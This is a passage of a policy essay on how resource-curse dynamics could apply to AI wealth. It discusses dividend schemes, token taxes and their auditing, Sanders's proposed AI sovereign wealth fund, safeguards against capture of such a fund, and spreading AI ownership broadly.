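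Alaska abolished its personal income tax in 1980, so cutting the dividend has become its substitute for raising taxes. A cut of 1,000 dollars costs a cleaner as much as an oil executive. People also notice a cut, much as they would notice a tax. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 per cent of voters opposed letting the government spend some of the fund's earnings. But when the legislature cuts the dividend, residents have no payment to withhold, so they can only respond by voting.

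Citizens would have even less influence without elections. In December 2010 Iran cut fuel and food subsidies and began paying nearly every citizen, rich or poor, the equivalent of about 45 dollars a month. This spread money well at first, but the government then let inflation reduce the payment's value to a few dollars, and Iranians had no way to insist on more.

### Paying citizens first and taxing them afterwards

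Some economists have proposed paying resource income to citizens and then taxing part of it back. In 2006 Martin Sandbu suggested giving each citizen a "natural wealth account" that would receive an equal share of the income. The government would have to tax these accounts to fund its spending. Todd Moss, of the Center for Global Development, later promoted a similar plan called "oil-to-cash". These plans are meant to recreate the tax bargain by giving citizens money that the government must then ask them for.

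Whether this would work depends on who controls the payment. Suppose a country has oil income of 100 and its government needs 30 for public services. Each arrangement in the table leaves citizens with 70. Suppose they then protest by withholding half of any tax they owe.

| Arrangement | Citizens receive | Tax | What the government loses in the protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government keeps 30 and pays out 70 | 70 | 0 | Nothing |
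| The government pays out 100, taxes back 30 and can change the payment | 100 | 30 | 15 in the first year, then nothing, because it pays out 15 less |
| Independent trustees pay out 100 under a fixed rule, and the government taxes back 30 | 100 | 30 | 15 every year |
| Trustees pay out 100 but deduct the tax first | 70 | 30 | Nothing |

Citizens gain lasting power over the government only if trustees pay out the full amount, whatever the government wants. The scheme also needs a tax that people can refuse to pay. A tax office would much rather deduct the tax at source, which is easier to administer, but that would defeat the scheme's purpose because people could no longer withhold the money.

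No country has tried the whole scheme. The closest test is Paler's pretend tax in Indonesia, which had only a small effect, and the experiments in Ghana and Uganda suggest that people may watch oil money just as closely without paying tax on it. This evidence concerns how citizens feel. It is harder to explain why a ruler would agree to the plan, since a ruler strong enough to keep the oil income has little reason to give it to citizens so that they can bargain with him. As with the limits in Wiens's model, a government is more likely to agree before the income arrives. Most AI income is still in the future, which is a reason to settle the rules early.

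### Taxing AI as governments tax oil

Macartan Humphreys, Jeffrey Sachs and Joseph Stiglitz argue in *Escaping the Resource Curse* (2007) that governments should find it easier to reduce inequality by taxing a resource in fixed supply than by taxing most other things. Higher taxes may lead some doctors to emigrate or work less, but they don't move or shrink an oilfield.

Frankel notes, however, that high prices lead companies to find more oil, so supply is fixed only at any one moment. He also suggests that oil was cheap before 1973 partly because Western companies expected governments to seize their fields and pumped quickly while they could. A heavy tax on oil therefore does the least harm when companies have already found the oil and trust the government not to change the terms.

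The supply of AI is much less fixed than the supply of oil. Of the things AI needs, land with a good electricity connection comes closest to being in fixed supply. But if a government taxed chips and models as heavily as Norway taxes oil, companies might make fewer of them or make them elsewhere.

Irwin and colleagues try to avoid the problem of companies leaving by taxing AI where customers use it. Their token tax is a surcharge on what people pay for a model's output. A Greek customer's tax would go to Greece even if the model ran in Texas, so countries without AI companies could share in the income.

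The cloud company that runs the model would check the bill. This is difficult because an AI company could report too few tokens, secretly use a cheaper model than the customer paid for, or misstate how much hidden "reasoning" text the model produced. Irwin and colleagues propose checks in three stages:

1. The cloud company compares the reported tokens with its own records.
2. If that fails, the government charges a standard amount for that type of model. Norway has a similar defence against companies that understate their oil sales, since it taxes them on an official "norm price".
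3. If the standard amount also fails, outside auditors examine how the model produced its output.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have not yet solved the technical problems of the first two stages. For now the tax would need the intrusive audits of the third stage, which AI companies would resist to protect their trade secrets. A firm could also avoid the tax by running an open-weight model on its own servers, since no one would bill it for using the model. Irwin and colleagues propose an international register of advanced chips to address this. They also expect the United States to threaten retaliation, as it did over European taxes on digital services, and suggest that groups of countries act together.

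Another weakness of the proposal is that it would not reduce employers' incentive to replace people with machines. It would tax only final consumers, so as not to discourage investment. A student would pay the tax on a chatbot subscription, but a company that replaced its bookkeepers with AI would not, because it is a business customer.

Dell also supports a tax on tokens or computing, which he compares to the severance taxes that American states charge when companies extract oil and gas. He reports that in 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a contribution of roughly 3 per cent of model revenues. Anthropic and OpenAI together reportedly earn revenues of about 135 billion dollars a year, so this would raise about 4 billion. Dell estimates that American governments collect 40 to 45 billion a year from royalties and severance taxes on oil and gas.

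*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper from a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, lists ten taxes on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and products, four on automation, and five general taxes, such as a wealth tax. Ramzanali does not recommend any one over the rest. He sees taxes as a way to check concentrated power as well as to raise revenue.

The items on his list share a purpose but differ in how well they would keep governments accountable. Local governments could levy property taxes on data centres, which would keep some of the income out of the national treasury. A faction that captured the national government would then control only part of the income. But states compete for data centres by offering tax exemptions, so these taxes may bring in little.

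A layoff tax works differently because it is meant to keep people in paid jobs, where they can strike and pay taxes the government needs. Suppose the tax is 10,000 dollars per job and persuades a company to keep 90 of 100 workers it had planned to replace. The government collects only 100,000 dollars from the layoff tax, but it still depends on taxes from the 90 workers who kept their jobs. The more layoffs the tax prevents, the more leverage citizens keep, though the tax then raises less money. If AI became far cheaper than people, however, a company would pay the 10,000 dollars per job and replace the workers anyway.

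### Giving the public shares in AI companies

The bill in the U.S. Senate comes from Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont. It would require AI companies with more than 200 million dollars a year in receipts from AI to pay a 50 per cent tax in new shares. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100 to a public fund. The existing owners would keep their shares but own only half the company.

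Supporters argue that a government may lawfully collect a tax in shares. LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* cites a 1929 case in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state used to restore oyster beds in the Chesapeake.

Sanders's Senate office calls this a one-time tax in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, but the bill would also apply it whenever a company later issued shares. Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth 100, and the company sells new shares to raise 25. It must also give the fund an equal number free. If the company is then worth 125, the new investors' shares are worth 25, the fund's 62.5 and the original private owners' 37.5, down from 50. Those owners would gain only if the new money increased the company's value by more than twice the amount invested, so they would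 have a strong reason to prefer that the company borrow instead.

The fund could pay out up to 5 per cent of its average value each year, for direct payments to people and for needs such as health care and housing. If it held the 7 trillion dollars that Sanders's office expects, that would be up to 350 billion a year, or about 1,000 dollars per American. Raising this amount in cash would be difficult. The bill bars any payout that would require the fund to sell its shares, and Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable. Because the fund would own half the shares, the companies would have to pay 700 billion in dividends for it to receive 350 billion. That total is more than two and a half times what Nvidia earns in a year at the pace of its October quarter.

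The bill is a long way from becoming law. In June, Mollenkamp (2026) wrote in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* that it was unlikely to pass under the Republicans. Democrats did well in the November elections, but the bill will lapse in January 2027. Someone would then have to reintroduce it, and President Trump could veto it.

AI companies have proposed milder versions. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) includes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, among other ideas the company calls "early and exploratory". Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* welcomes the fund, arguing that wealth will increasingly go to whoever owns the machines. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's paper also suggests higher capital gains taxes for top earners and taxes on companies' AI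 earnings.

Futurism quotes OpenAI as saying that policymakers and AI companies should work out together where the fund's money would come from. It objects that the fund would tie public welfare to the industry's booms and busts. An AI slump would reduce both tax revenue and the value of a fund that held mainly AI shares. Norway reduces a similar risk by investing its oil money in thousands of companies abroad, most of them unconnected with oil.

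According to *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success*, a blog post that cites the Financial Times, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since suggested giving 5 per cent of the company to a fund that would pay both the government and citizens. He suggested that other leading AI companies do the same. For each trillion dollars that the companies are worth, 5 per cent comes to about 150 dollars per American. If the fund paid out a twentieth of that every year, each person would get about 7 dollars.

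### A fund that frees the government from its citizens

A fund large enough to support the population would also give the government income that citizens could not withhold, which is the kind behind the political resource curse. At its expected size, Sanders's fund would not make the United States a rentier state, because the 350 billion dollars it would pay each year is slightly less than the federal government collected in corporate tax in fiscal 2026. The danger would be greatest in the situation for which people most want the fund, when AI replaces labour. If the shares became ten times as valuable while taxes on wages shrank, the fund could pay 3.5 trillion dollars a year and might become the government's largest source of income.

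Control of the companies could matter even more than the money. Norway's fund is not allowed to hold more than 10 per cent of the voting shares in a foreign company, and it does not invest in Norway at all, so a Norwegian government cannot use it to run businesses at home. Sanders's fund would hold half of every large American AI company and use its votes to put directors on their boards. If AI did much of the work of soldiers and officials, whoever controlled the fund would influence the companies supplying that AI. Groups that wanted control of those companies would then compete for control of the fund.

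Defenders of a public fund can fairly reply that private ownership of the shares is no safer, because a few owners with that much wealth could become an oligarchy. They also propose several ways to prevent a ruler from taking control of the fund.

**Independent trustees.** Seven commissioners would run Sanders's fund. The president would appoint them with the Senate's consent and could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. No more than four could belong to one party, none could own AI shares, and the commission would publish its votes at least every quarter. These are serious protections, but the president would choose every commissioner from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and one party often holds all three offices.

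Courts may also strike down the protection against dismissal. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a similar protection for the head of the federal consumer finance agency. In 2025 it let President Trump keep members of other agencies out of office while they challenged their dismissals.

**Individual accounts.** If each citizen owned shares directly, the government would have to tax citizens to get the income, as in Sandbu's plan. But people can lose such ownership, as many did in Russia. In 1992 the government there gave citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold theirs cheaply, and others put them in investment funds that collapsed. A ban on selling the shares would prevent this. However, a government could still threaten to freeze its opponents' accounts, so courts would need to protect the accounts.

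**Constitutional limits.** Alaska offers unusually good evidence because its fund's principal and dividend have different legal protection. The constitution protects the principal, which has survived fifty years of budget fights. The dividend is protected only by ordinary law, and the governor halved it when money ran short. But Alaska has courts that can enforce its constitution against the governor, whereas Kuwait's emir could suspend parts of his country's constitution.

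A stricter limit would let the fund pay citizens but never the government. Sanders's bill would instead let Congress vote on each year's payout and spend it on public services, so Americans might argue about it every year, as Alaskans do. A government barred from using the income would have to raise taxes to pay for schools and soldiers, and citizens would keep some ability to refuse those taxes. But a government short of money would have a strong reason to repeal the ban. The ban would be safest if people already paid taxes and voted in working elections, as they did in Norway before the oil.

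### Spreading the technology itself

Drago and Laine expect institutions alone to fail, because a government that no longer needs its people would always have an incentive to undo their protections. They therefore want people to remain economically useful. In the short term, they would have companies build AI that assists workers instead of replacing them. Later, each person would control AI that acts on their behalf. They would also make institutions more democratic and develop defences against the misuse of AI. Without such defences, they argue, giving many people powerful AI could cause disasters, and fear of disasters would give governments a reason to centralise it again.

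They support this with an example from ancient warfare. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, so a small elite in chariots could dominate a battlefield. Iron was much more plentiful, so it could arm large numbers of infantry, and power became less concentrated. On this view, the kind of technology people build can change who has power, even without new laws.

Spreading ownership of useful AI addresses the problem at an earlier stage than the other remedies do. If many people own useful AI, no small group can take control of it, and the state has to tax a broad population because that population earns the income. But wide access does not guarantee anyone an income, because nobody can charge much for work that everybody's AI can do, and the rent would go to the owners of whatever was still scarce. People would keep some bargaining power if they had skills or local knowledge that AI lacked,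 or if they owned some of the scarce things, such as chips.

It also matters whether people own their AI or rent it. OpenAI's policy paper treats access to AI as being as basic to economic life as literacy or electricity, according to The Decoder. Rented AI is like electricity, because the company that supplies it can cut it off, or a government can order the company to. An open-weight model on a person's own computer is closer to literacy, which nobody can take away, although it is less capable than the best models and still needs a chip that someone else made.
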